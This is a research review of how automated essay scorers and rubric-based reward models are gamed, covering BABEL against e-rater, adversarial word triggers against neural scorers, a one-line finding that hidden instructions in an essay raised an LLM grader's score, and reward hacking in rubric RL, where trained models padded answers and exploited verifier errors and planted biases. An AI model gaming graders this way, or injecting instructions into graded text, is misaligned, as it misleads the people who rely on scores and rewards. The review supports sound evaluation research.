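| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

These essays are all equally meaningless, so they come close to the experiment that Kobrin and colleagues proposed for human raters, in which length changes and quality stays the same. The test is rough because the 38 essays answered only eight different questions and Perelman did not assign lengths at random. Still, no essay under 600 words got a 6, and two-thirds of the longest ones did.

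The site also sent comments, one of which credited a BABEL essay with "a clear and insightful position on the issue". The comments are presumably stock descriptions attached to each score, but a student using the site to prepare would have no way of knowing that. Only one submission drew an advisory. The site gave it a 0 and warned that at 1,071 words it was too long to score accurately.

BABEL is strong evidence that e-rater's measurements did not depend on an essay making sense, but much weaker evidence about what a candidate could gain. To reproduce a 950-word BABEL essay in the GRE's 30 minutes, a candidate would have to memorise pages of incoherent prose and then type 32 words a minute without a pause. GRE-type essays in the study of shell text averaged only about 426 words, and the BABEL essays nearest to that length mostly got 4s, which is far too high for gibberish but not a top score.

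In the real test, e-rater's score did not yet count towards the result. A BABEL essay that got a 1 from the first reader and a 5 from e-rater would have gone to another reader, who would surely have given it a very low score too.

### ETS scores 100,000 BABEL essays

BABEL appeared in the press in April 2014. Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, which ETS published that July, acknowledged that people could trick an early version of e-rater but said developers had since changed or removed most of the mechanisms responsible. Cahill and colleagues, two at ETS and one at Hunter College, published a detailed answer to BABEL four years later.

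The researchers chose 100 questions at random from five writing tasks in three high-stakes tests. Two tasks came from a graduate admissions test, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English. They picked out the main terms in each question by hand, gave them to BABEL as keywords and collected at least 1,000 essays per question. They put the total at 106,239, although the figures in their table add up to 109,211.

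The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, which confirmed Perelman's result on a scale he could not have afforded. It issued no advisories for any of them. The 2016 version, which had three new features, was somewhat stricter. Many essays on the graduate test and on the English test's opinion task dropped by a point, often to a 3. Scores on the teachers' test changed only slightly.

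Scores on the other English task did not change, even though the new measure of source use was available for it. Perelman, reading the charts in the paper, says that almost all the essays on this task still got a 5. The task asks candidates to summarise how the arguments in two sources compare. It is the only one of the five tasks where a correct answer has definite content, so nonsense ought to be easiest to recognise there.

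Cahill and colleagues then examined why the essays scored so well. They compared each feature's values in BABEL essays and real essays using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For vocabulary it was 1.00 on all five tasks, so every BABEL essay used rarer vocabulary than any real essay in the sample. Grammaticality and word length were nearly as distinct, at 0.97 or above. The coherence measure separated the two groups less well, at only 0.22 to 0.59 on four of the tasks, although it might have seemed the most likely to expose nonsense.

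E-rater therefore had enough information to detect that something was badly wrong. Cahill and colleagues suggest that it didn't use this information because it adds up weighted features. In a weighted sum, a vocabulary score far higher than any student has ever produced adds more points than an ordinary good vocabulary would, rather than triggering a warning.

### The BABEL advisory

A different kind of program can flag extreme values as suspicious. Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest, which classifies an essay by a vote among many decision trees, on the measurements e-rater already made. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to those measurements, such as whether the essay's words are rarer than a certain level, then labels the essay as BABEL or genuine.

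For genuine examples, the researchers used candidates' essays on the same questions, chosen to have e-rater scores similar to those of the BABEL essays. Otherwise, the program might have learned only to separate high-scoring essays from low-scoring ones. After training on 165,070 essays, it correctly labelled all 41,260 essays in a separate test set, 21,851 of which came from BABEL.

The perfect result is less remarkable because the vocabulary measure separated the two groups almost by itself, and because the test essays came from the same program and answered the same 100 questions as the training essays. The result shows that ETS can recognise BABEL's output, but not how well the filter would handle a different nonsense generator or a person who mixes nonsense into sensible prose.

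How often the filter flags honest candidates matters more for an operational test. Cahill and colleagues ran the filter on 434,656 essays from real exams.

| Task | Real essays checked | Essays flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate admissions, opinion | 70,874 | 1 |
| Graduate admissions, analysis of an argument | 71,023 | 1 |
| Teachers' test, opinion | 10,749 | 0 |
| English test, opinion | 142,888 | 12 |
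| English test, summary of sources | 139,122 | 76 |

The abstract gives the total number of flagged essays as 76, but that is the figure for the last task alone, and the column adds up to 90. Either way, the filter flagged about one essay in 5,000. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, and had given 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2. Sending such essays to another reader could do very little harm.

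The paper prints part of one flagged essay, about controlling an invasive flatworm. The essay is full of misspellings and odd phrases, such as "perusing section" where the writer presumably meant "reading passage" and "characteristic predators" where she meant "natural predators". The wording may just be poor English, but replacing words with synonyms that don't fit the context produces similar phrases, so the filter may have caught a clumsy attempt at the trick that Bejar and colleagues simulated.

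These figures show that the filter rarely gives a false alarm. ETS could not use them to work out how many candidates were trying to exploit the engine in other ways, because nobody knew which of the other 434,566 essays contained memorised or padded text.

### Measuring whether the words belong together

Cahill and colleagues wanted a measure that would detect the lack of connection between the words in BABEL's essays, because they recognised that the rare words were not the real problem. In one of their examples, BABEL produced a question about why holiday is "so boisterous to gluttony". Replacing the rare words with common ones, so that holiday is rowdy to greed, makes the question no clearer.

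They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words after processing a very large amount of text. In this case each word had 300 numbers, derived from 100 billion words of news. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "bus" and "train", get similar lists. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. For an essay with n content words,

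cohesion = sum of the cosines for all pairs of words ÷ number of pairs, where the number of pairs is n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

BABEL essays had average cohesion scores between 0.092 and 0.096 on all five tasks, while real essays averaged between 0.114 and 0.135 on four of them. On those four, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only about as cohesive as the least cohesive real essays. On the fifth task, which asked for a summary of sources, real essays averaged 0.103 and the two groups overlapped considerably, so a threshold strict enough to catch most BABEL essays would also catch many real ones.

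This measure is more promising than the BABEL filter because it doesn't depend on one program's vocabulary. But it ignores word order, so shuffling the words of a good essay wouldn't change its measured cohesion. Tom's essay, which said several times that free buses would help various people, would also pass because its words are closely related, even though it has little argument.

### What ETS and Perelman disagree about

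ETS and Perelman agree that no candidate is likely to write like BABEL in an exam. Cahill and colleagues call such text an extreme form of gaming and say that students could not produce it naturally, or even from memory. They say that BABEL exposed a weakness, that essays exploiting it can now trigger an advisory, and that in high-stakes tests essays already go to expert readers when e-rater and a human rater disagree by a large margin. They also concede that developers will not think of everything and depend partly on outsiders to find new problems.

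Perelman starts from the same premise, that no student can use BABEL in an exam, but concludes that a filter for it is "a solution in search of a problem". He built the program to show that e-rater's measure of good writing had nothing to do with meaning, and detecting BABEL essays doesn't fix that. A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, was blunter, accusing ETS of trying to "catch the people highlighting our failure" when it could have been doing its own job better. That is a little unfair, because the ETS paper also tested a new measure of cohesion, though the measure was not yet part of the engine.

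Perelman worries most about coached students. He expects teachers and test-preparation companies to teach a milder form of BABEL's methods, with memorised lists of long words, inflated paragraphs and pairs of synonymous adverbs, such as "undoubtedly and indubitably". He thinks the filter "almost certainly" will not detect such essays.

He is very probably right about the filter. It works because BABEL's vocabulary is completely outside the range of real essays, whereas a coached student's would be at the upper end of that range, with that of people who read a lot. Cahill and colleagues themselves say that text with a little nonsense in it would be harder to identify than text that is all nonsense.

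Coached students may not gain as much as BABEL did. In the most relevant experiment, Bejar and colleagues found that a modest number of rare words usually did not raise an essay's score. BABEL's best scores also depended on lengths that few candidates could reach in half an hour. Cahill and colleagues, citing Bejar, say it isn't clear whether an essay with only a fraction of BABEL's nonsense would score as well. Writing more is therefore the trick most likely to help a real candidate, and the filter for BABEL does not address it.

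ETS's other defence, the human reader, is weakest for these candidates. A second person reads a BABEL essay because the human and machine scores differ so widely, but hardly any candidate could cause a gap that large. A coached student's padding might raise e-rater's score by only half a point, which is too little to trigger a second reading. Under the averaging rule that ETS had adopted by 2020, she could then keep the quarter-point gain described in the section on formulaic essays. A coaching school could sell the same technique to thousands of students.

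ETS told candidates that GRE essay scores mainly reflected critical thinking and analytical writing. Perelman argues that students from poorer families will believe this and work on their arguments, while those who can afford a preparation course will learn what e-rater counts. He wanted ETS to publish the engine's criteria for every applicant. That would be fairer, though it would presumably also lead more people to write for the engine.

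Perelman opposes machine scoring in exams but accepts computers in the classroom as an aid to revision, and even for assessment that helps students improve. Yet exams have more safeguards than practice software, which may give a student a 6 and a compliment for nonsense, with nobody to correct the score.

None of these experiments measured what an ordinary candidate can achieve under exam conditions. Some of the writers in 2001 were students, but ETS had explained the engine to them and they had nothing at stake. Bejar and colleagues altered essays after the candidates had finished them, and BABEL's essays had no human writer. To settle the argument, researchers could teach a random half of a group of test takers to pad their paragraphs and use rare words, and spend the same time teaching the other half to develop an argument. Both groups would then write timed essays for e-rater and human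 raters. If the first group's scores rose more than the second's with e-rater but not with human raters, Perelman would have evidence that coaching can inflate e-rater's scores. Neither his article nor ETS's reports such a trial.

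## Whether neural and language-model graders can be gamed in the same ways

The BABEL essay generator exploited measurements that ETS had designed and described in print, such as average word length. Newer graders have no such list of measurements. Some are neural networks that learn from scored essays which patterns go with high marks, and others are large language models that follow written instructions. Researchers can test whether the old tricks work on these graders by altering real answers and comparing the scores before and after.

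### Scoring the same answers before and after a trick

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, used this method in their study of short-answer engines. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, a patent held by ETS, call the change in the average score the score lift:

score lift = average score of the altered answers − average score of the original answers.

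Suppose an engine gives 100 answers an average score of 2.0. Someone then adds 15 words from the question to each answer, and the average rises to 2.3. The 0.3 increase is unearned because the added words contain no new ideas.

The patent includes results for three engines and ten questions. A program repeated each answer up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question and inserted up to 30 academic words, making these changes alone and in combination. Two extra copies of an answer raised the most vulnerable engine's scores by an average of only 0.18 points. For four of the ten questions, though, the best combination of changes raised that engine's average by more than a point. All three engines gave some credit for words from the question.

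Those larger figures come from trying 53 combinations and keeping the best one for each question. A student who had to guess would usually gain less. The maximum is still worth knowing because a coaching company that could submit unlimited practice answers might find the best combination.

An average can also hide gains for individual students. If an engine raises half of the altered answers by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average lift is zero, although half of the students who tried the trick would gain from it.

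### Neural scorers before large language models

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, dealt with this problem by counting separately how many scores rose and how many fell. They tested four neural scorers and EASE, the older feature-based engine. Their toolkit altered 2,600 school essays on eight questions, changing up to a quarter of each essay. It could add song lyrics, irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia or false statements, or delete sentences, shuffle them or damage their grammar.

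The five scorers treated the altered essays very differently. EASE gave about 82 per cent of them higher scores than the originals. LSTM-MoT, a neural scorer, raised the scores of only about 9 per cent of the essays with added text, and when it lowered a score, the average drop was 27 per cent of the scale. Another neural scorer, a memory network that compares each essay with stored examples of every grade, raised the scores of about half of the altered essays and lowered the rest by similar amounts. Kabra and colleagues conclude in their abstract that unrelated text raises scores on average, but this is clearly not true of LSTM-MoT.

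They also asked 200 people to judge some of the altered essays. About 92 per cent gave a lower score to an essay with song lyrics added, and 69 per cent to one with shuffled sentences. The participants saw the original next to the altered version, which may have made them stricter than a rater who reads a shuffled essay among others. Even so, a scorer that gives a higher score to the version with lyrics is clearly measuring the wrong thing.

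In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) found two kinds of failure, which they named overstability and oversensitivity, in each of the three neural scorers they tested. A scorer is overstable if a large change to an essay hardly changes its score, and oversensitive if a small change affects the score a lot.

Shuffling an essay's sentences revealed overstability. Scores changed by an average of 10 per cent for one scorer and only 2 and 3 per cent for the other two, and almost half of the changes were increases. Two professional raters, each with more than five years' experience in language testing, agreed that shuffled essays should have lost marks.

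To demonstrate oversensitivity, the researchers used each scorer's internal calculations to search for short strings of words that strongly affected scores. Adding three words to a 350-word essay could move its score by half the scale. On one question, a single set of three words raised every essay's score. In the results listed for five questions, three-word strings raised between 41 and 100 per cent of the scores, depending on the question and the scorer.

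Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, had already used integrated gradients to find a likely explanation for why shuffling an essay can have too little effect on its score and three words can have too much. The technique starts from a blank input, gradually turns it into the real essay and tracks how much each word contributes to the change in score. If a blank essay scores 0, the words' contributions add up to the essay's score.

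About 31 per cent of an essay's words were enough to reproduce the score from SkipFlow, one of the scorers, to within a point, and about 51 per cent were enough for the memory network. Word order made little difference. If a score depends mostly on which words from a fairly small group are present, shuffling the essay barely changes it, but adding a few of the most influential words can raise it sharply.

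Some of the influential words were rare and had appeared mainly in essays with a particular score. If only four training essays contain the word "lighthouse" and all four got top marks, the scorer may learn to give credit for "lighthouse", although no teacher would. Page had a reason to think that uncommon words went with good diction, but a neural network can rely on proxies that nobody chose or notices until someone looks for them.

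An ordinary student could not find these words, because the search requires access to the scorer's internals. But words found for one question often worked on others too, so someone with access could produce a list for many candidates to memorise.

These scorers did not always reward the long, rare words that Perelman expected to raise scores. Parekh and colleagues found that "propinquity" and "legerdemain" counted against an essay. On one question scored from 1 to 6, SkipFlow gave BABEL's nonsense an average of 2.0, but a scorer based on the language model BERT gave it 5.6. The BERT scorer's developers had trained it to recognise essays with shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays, but this did not protect it from BABEL's nonsense.

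Singla and colleagues also built a filter that used a language model to measure how predictable an essay's wording was. On one question, it caught every shuffled essay and every BABEL essay, and let through 99.1 per cent of normal ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 900 essays in an exam with 100,000 honest candidates, far more than ETS's filter for BABEL would.

### Duplicated text in a newer scorer

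Repeating paragraphs was the most effective trick against e-rater in 2001. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that duplicating text could still inflate scores from an essay scorer based on DeBERTa, a transformer. Transformers are neural networks that interpret each word in light of the words around it. The DeBERTa scorer agrees better with human raters than older engines do, but it was "highly susceptible" to duplication. According to Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, duplicating an essay changed its score by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale.

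The network probably learned from human raters to reward length, as e-rater did. Few if any of its training essays would have contained the same text twice, so it had little chance to learn that a second copy adds nothing.

### Walsh and Ivan's test of a language-model system

Walsh and Ivan tried duplication and several other tricks on a system that uses a large language model differently. It scores a situational judgment test, in which students read or watch a scenario and write what they would do. In one scenario, two friends lead a group project. One pushes a strict schedule, and the other wants the group to have more say in dividing up the work. Students have to explain how the friends could have worked better with the group to plan the project, and a good answer might suggest a way to settle the disagreement.

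The language model judges whether an answer shows particular behaviours of this kind. A regression then weights those judgments to predict a human rating from 1 to 5. The weighting resembles Page's method from the 1960s, but the judgments are much closer to the construct than the commas and word lengths he used. Walsh and Ivan built the system from 26,571 answers by 910 students and report that it performed about as well as trained human raters.

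For the experiment, they chose 545 answers by 318 students, with roughly equal numbers at each level of quality. They added four kinds of text to the end of every answer and scored the results. The last column gives Cohen's d, which, like Hedges' g, measures the change in standard deviations.

| Text added | Average length in words | Average score | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
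| A second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A formulaic sentence | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Duplication lowered scores here, although it had raised them by nearly a point in Ravindran and Choi's experiment. Restating the scenario made the answers 77 per cent longer but did not raise scores. This makes sense if the model scores particular behaviours, because a student who suggests a team meeting twice has still made only one suggestion.

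The formulaic sentence was the only addition that worked. In it, the writer promised to approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental way, which a student could write about almost any disagreement. It is shell text, but it also mentions behaviour the test is meant to reward. The average gain of 0.17 points is small, but the spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence. A coaching company could try hundreds and combine the best, much as the program in the ETS patent tried combinations of tricks.

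Spelling errors also had very little effect on the system's scores. When Walsh and Ivan changed 30 per cent of the characters at random, the text became barely legible, but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 40 per cent, it fell to 2.24. Ignoring bad spelling is a strength in a test of teamwork, but it would be a serious fault in the NAPLAN writing test, where spelling is one of the skills assessed.

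To test the effect of vocabulary and sentence structure, they had another language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels without changing the meaning. They measured reading level with a formula based on syllables per word and words per sentence. The original answers were at about a US tenth-grade level and scored 3.11 on average. The versions rewritten for third grade averaged 2.89, and those rewritten at a level just beyond high school averaged 3.22.

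Walsh and Ivan reasonably call the effect very small or negligible for answers up to about six grades apart. Over the whole range, however, the difference is 0.33 points, about twice the effect of the formulaic sentence. Some of this difference may come from lost content, because the simplest versions averaged only 42 words. But the most complex versions were also shorter than the originals and still scored slightly higher, so sophisticated wording may itself raise scores a little.

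Off-topic answers scored badly. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell to 1.69, and 35 per cent of the answers got the lowest possible score. Answers paired with a different question about the same skill averaged 2.38. A candidate who memorised a good all-purpose answer about collaboration might therefore get some credit for it, though less than for answering the question.

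These results are encouraging, but both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, as they disclose. They tested only one system, on answers of about 54 words, and the test was not meant to measure writing quality. Any of these differences, as well as the language model, could explain the contrast with Ravindran and Choi. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of scorer the same essays and the same duplicated text.

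### Language models as essay graders in Estonia

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on full argumentative essays, where writing quality does count. It used 1,545 essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's national exams, about half by ninth-graders and half by twelfth-graders. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria worth up to 3 points apiece, for a maximum of 27.

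The researchers gave each model an essay with one criterion at a time, so that the score on one criterion would not affect the others. This avoids the overlap between scores that Humphry found in NAPLAN, but it may remove the protection against gaming that a marker's overall impression provides.

Some models gave much higher scores than the human graders, and others gave lower ones. GPT-4.1 scored the twelfth-grade essays 4.7 points higher on average than people did, and stronger instructions not to be lenient reduced the difference only to 4.3. On the ninth-grade essays, its scores were 1.7 points too high, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 3.7 points too low. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

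Karjus and colleagues' table shows that only 36 to 68 per cent of the models' total scores fell within the range of the human scores, depending on the model and the grade. Their conclusion wrongly states that the scores always did. Human graders are not very consistent either. In the real twelfth-grade exam in 2024, 8.5 per cent of essays needed a third reader because the first two disagreed too much.

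A lenient grader isn't necessarily easy to game. If it adds 4 points to every essay, the ranking stays the same, and the exam board can subtract the 4 points. It matters more which essays get the extra points. Karjus and colleagues cite two 2024 evaluations, by Olivos and by Lundgren, which found that language models tended to reward surface fluency over deeper reasoning in academic writing. If that holds for school essays, a fluent essay with weak reasoning would do better with a model than with a careful teacher.

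Their comparison of total scores cannot settle this, or whether the models reward length more than people do. Kobrin and colleagues proposed an experiment on length that could settle both questions if it included polished versions of the essays as well as longer ones, and if both models and people scored them.

The older weaknesses could also return if exam boards combine language models with conventional software. Karjus and colleagues recommend using whichever tool works best for each criterion. In their trials, feature-counting software matched human graders more closely than the language models did on punctuation and spelling. Its useful measures of vocabulary included average word length and the share of rare words, both of which a student can raise by memorising a list of long, rare words.

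### A model that graded its own essays

Karjus and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam. They gave the model the task, two source texts and a version of the rubric rewritten as advice, then had it grade the essays under the stricter instructions. Nineteen of the 20 essays got the full 27 points, and the other got 26. The same grader gave the students' essays an average of 18.2. Of the 764 student essays, one human grader had given full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both.

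No human graded the 20 machine-written essays, so their near-perfect scores have at least three possible explanations. The essays may have been better than the students', since GPT-4.1 writes fluently and wasn't working under exam pressure. The model may give higher scores to text like its own. Or it may have been good at including whatever the rubric mentioned, which is also a concern when developers train one model on another's judgments. Having people grade the essays without knowing who wrote them would help separate the first explanation from the others, and having an unrelated model grade them would help test the second.

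Karjus and colleagues favour a version of the third explanation. They think the result shows how far current rubrics describe features of a text that a model can reliably produce, and they point out that students could in principle use the published criteria to produce the same features. NAPLAN's critics described the same problem, except that a language model can follow all nine criteria at once without weeks of practice.

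Instructions hidden in an essay can also raise the grade a language model gives it, as Karjus and colleagues found in a small test of GPT-4.1.

They want people to keep responsibility for final grades. They suggest one arrangement in which a human and a machine each grade the essay and a human moderator resolves large discrepancies. Estonia currently averages two human graders' scores for a twelfth-grade essay and calls in a third grader if the scores differ by more than 30 per cent. If it kept that threshold for a human and a machine, a moderator would see the most blatant manipulation but, as on the GRE, would usually not see essays that gained only a little from polished wording or a few stock sentences.

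## Language models trained on rubric scores

In the Estonian study, GPT-4.1 got near-perfect marks simply by following advice based on the rubric. Developers can also use rubric scores to train a model. The model writes many answers, another model scores them against written criteria, and a training program adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If answers can score higher without being better, training will tend to strengthen whatever raised the score, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

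### How a rubric score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a program gives it a numerical score called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code, but most medical questions can't be checked this way.

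A rubric reward fills the gap. Each question, or prompt, comes with its own list of weighted criteria, and a second language model, the verifier, decides yes or no on each one. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights.

For example, someone writes that they have twisted an ankle and can't put weight on it, and asks what to do. An invented rubric for this question has three criteria: telling the person to have the ankle examined promptly for a fracture (weight 5), explaining how to reduce swelling (weight 3), and advising them to see a doctor if it gets worse (weight 2). The model writes four answers.

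| Answer | Prompt examination (5) | Swelling (3) | Doctor if worse (2) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| D | No | No | Yes | 0.2 |

B and C get the same reward, although C leaves someone with a possible fracture at home with an ice pack.

A common training procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers by subtracting the average reward, 0.55, from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.29. The results are about 1.6 for A, −0.2 for B and C, and −1.2 for D. The procedure makes the wording of answers with positive values more probable and that of the others less probable. It applies one value to the whole answer, so if A also contained a needless paragraph about running shoes, training would reinforce that paragraph too.

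### Why developers adopted rubric rewards

Before rubric rewards, developers often trained a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, objected that such models need many human comparisons and tend to learn superficial preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. Developers can more simply have a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, but the rating doesn't show what the answer did well. A rubric shows which criteria earned the reward.

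Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric gives 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending a safe dose, and fewer for showing the calculation and explaining the caution. The only negative criterion penalises an answer for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, so a model can satisfy every item by adding content.

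The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on simple 1-to-10 ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7 per cent. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum, much like a holistic rater with a list of things to consider.

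The multiple-choice result is good evidence that the model learned something from training, because that test has an answer key. The larger gain on HealthBench is less certain, because Gunjal and colleagues used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, to give rewards during training and to score HealthBench afterwards. A habit that earned undeserved rewards in training could also have raised the HealthBench score.

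Rubric rewards have spread quickly since then. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, reports that developers now also use these rewards on tasks whose answers can be checked, because a correct final answer doesn't show how good the reasoning was.

### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

A rubric reward can rise misleadingly when the verifier credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or when the answer meets the criteria but is still poor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues developed their method, and three researchers worked on both papers.

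Researchers studying verifier error trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its judgments were not used in training.

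Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of decisions in medicine and 76 per cent in science. The strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent in both. In science, about four-fifths of the weak verifier's errors favoured the answer, so the model had many opportunities to gain undeserved credit.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer 300 test questions. They took the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

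| Subject | Verifier | Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In the panel's judgment, nearly two-thirds of the new credit by the end of the weak medical run was for things the answers omitted or got wrong. The strong verifier greatly reduced the problem, but about a fifth of its new credit was still undeserved.

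The share of new credit given by mistake can rise even if the model isn't exploiting more errors, because once the model has made most of the improvements it can, a verifier's occasional mistakes account for more of the new credit. The quality of the answers is better evidence. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's reward kept rising. HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, and then fell to 0.28 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached about 0.32 and stayed there.

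Even the weak verifier helped at first, and the trained model ended up better than the untrained one on both measures. The damage came from continuing to train after the real gains stopped. Versions with two and four times as many parameters showed a similar rise in undeserved credit, but all of these models are small by current standards.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds of error. The last column applies each kind to the invented ankle question.

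| Error | Share | Case from the study | Invented illustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three items, each explained, and the verifier accepted several examples without checking | The criterion requires rest, ice and elevation, but the answer mentions only ice |
| Credit for something unstated | 34.6% | The verifier accepted a recommendation that lacked the required reason | The criterion requires a warning about a fracture, but the answer only says to see a doctor |
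| Credit for something merely similar | 29.4% | The verifier accepted a related concept in place of the required one | The criterion requires an X-ray, but the answer recommends physiotherapy |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same, so a better verifier seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. Language models sorted the errors into types, so the exact proportions depend on how accurately they did so. Human markers can make similar mistakes, for example by filling in a reason that a student left out.

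### Verifier error in other experiments

Developers still use weak verifiers because they have to score every answer at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that their stronger judge cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, their training judge. They had both judges score answers to questions outside the training set. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

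A difference in strictness does not easily explain the decline, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but its scores would still rise when the other judge's did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's own errors might have changed as the answers changed. Their work is not a fully independent check on Mahmoud and colleagues, because the two teams share a company and one author. As a remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each step.

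In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutions deliberately introduced an error into a judge's scores, so they did not have to decide which judge to believe. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature. They tried four such features: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They tested each on two sets of questions, one about health and one about following instructions.

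The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. It did not do so with blessings in the instruction-following task or with the special format in health, perhaps because it rarely produced those features there by chance and so seldom received the bonus.

Across the six settings, models tended to exploit a feature sooner if it was associated with good answers. In the instruction-following task, the model was exploiting the bonus for certain words by step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only by step 478. Early in training, the words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, whereas self-praise had appeared more often in bad ones. Ellis Page's proxies were also associated with good writing at first. Here, that association gave the model an early incentive to produce a feature that had no value in itself.

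The planted errors lowered performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted bonus scored 47.4, and one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. The bonus of 0.5 was large and perfectly consistent, so the experiment shows that models can find and exploit a judge's biases, but not how often ordinary verifiers have biases this strong.

### When the rubric leaves something out

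Mahmoud and colleagues also asked what happens when the verifier applies the rubric well. They compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The three panel models judged the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

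| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved. The answers had also grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the verifier had to check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that an answer meets by avoiding a fault, such as a false statement, carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the others that it met fell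 from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong with it. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the listed faults from their rubrics made no difference to the trained model's score. They suspected that their language models had listed faults the trained model was unlikely to commit.

The evidence that presence-based criteria caused the decline is only correlational. Across training, answers to the same question that met more of these criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had no relation to the number of criteria met (−0.01), and at a constant error rate, an answer that makes more claims contains more false ones.

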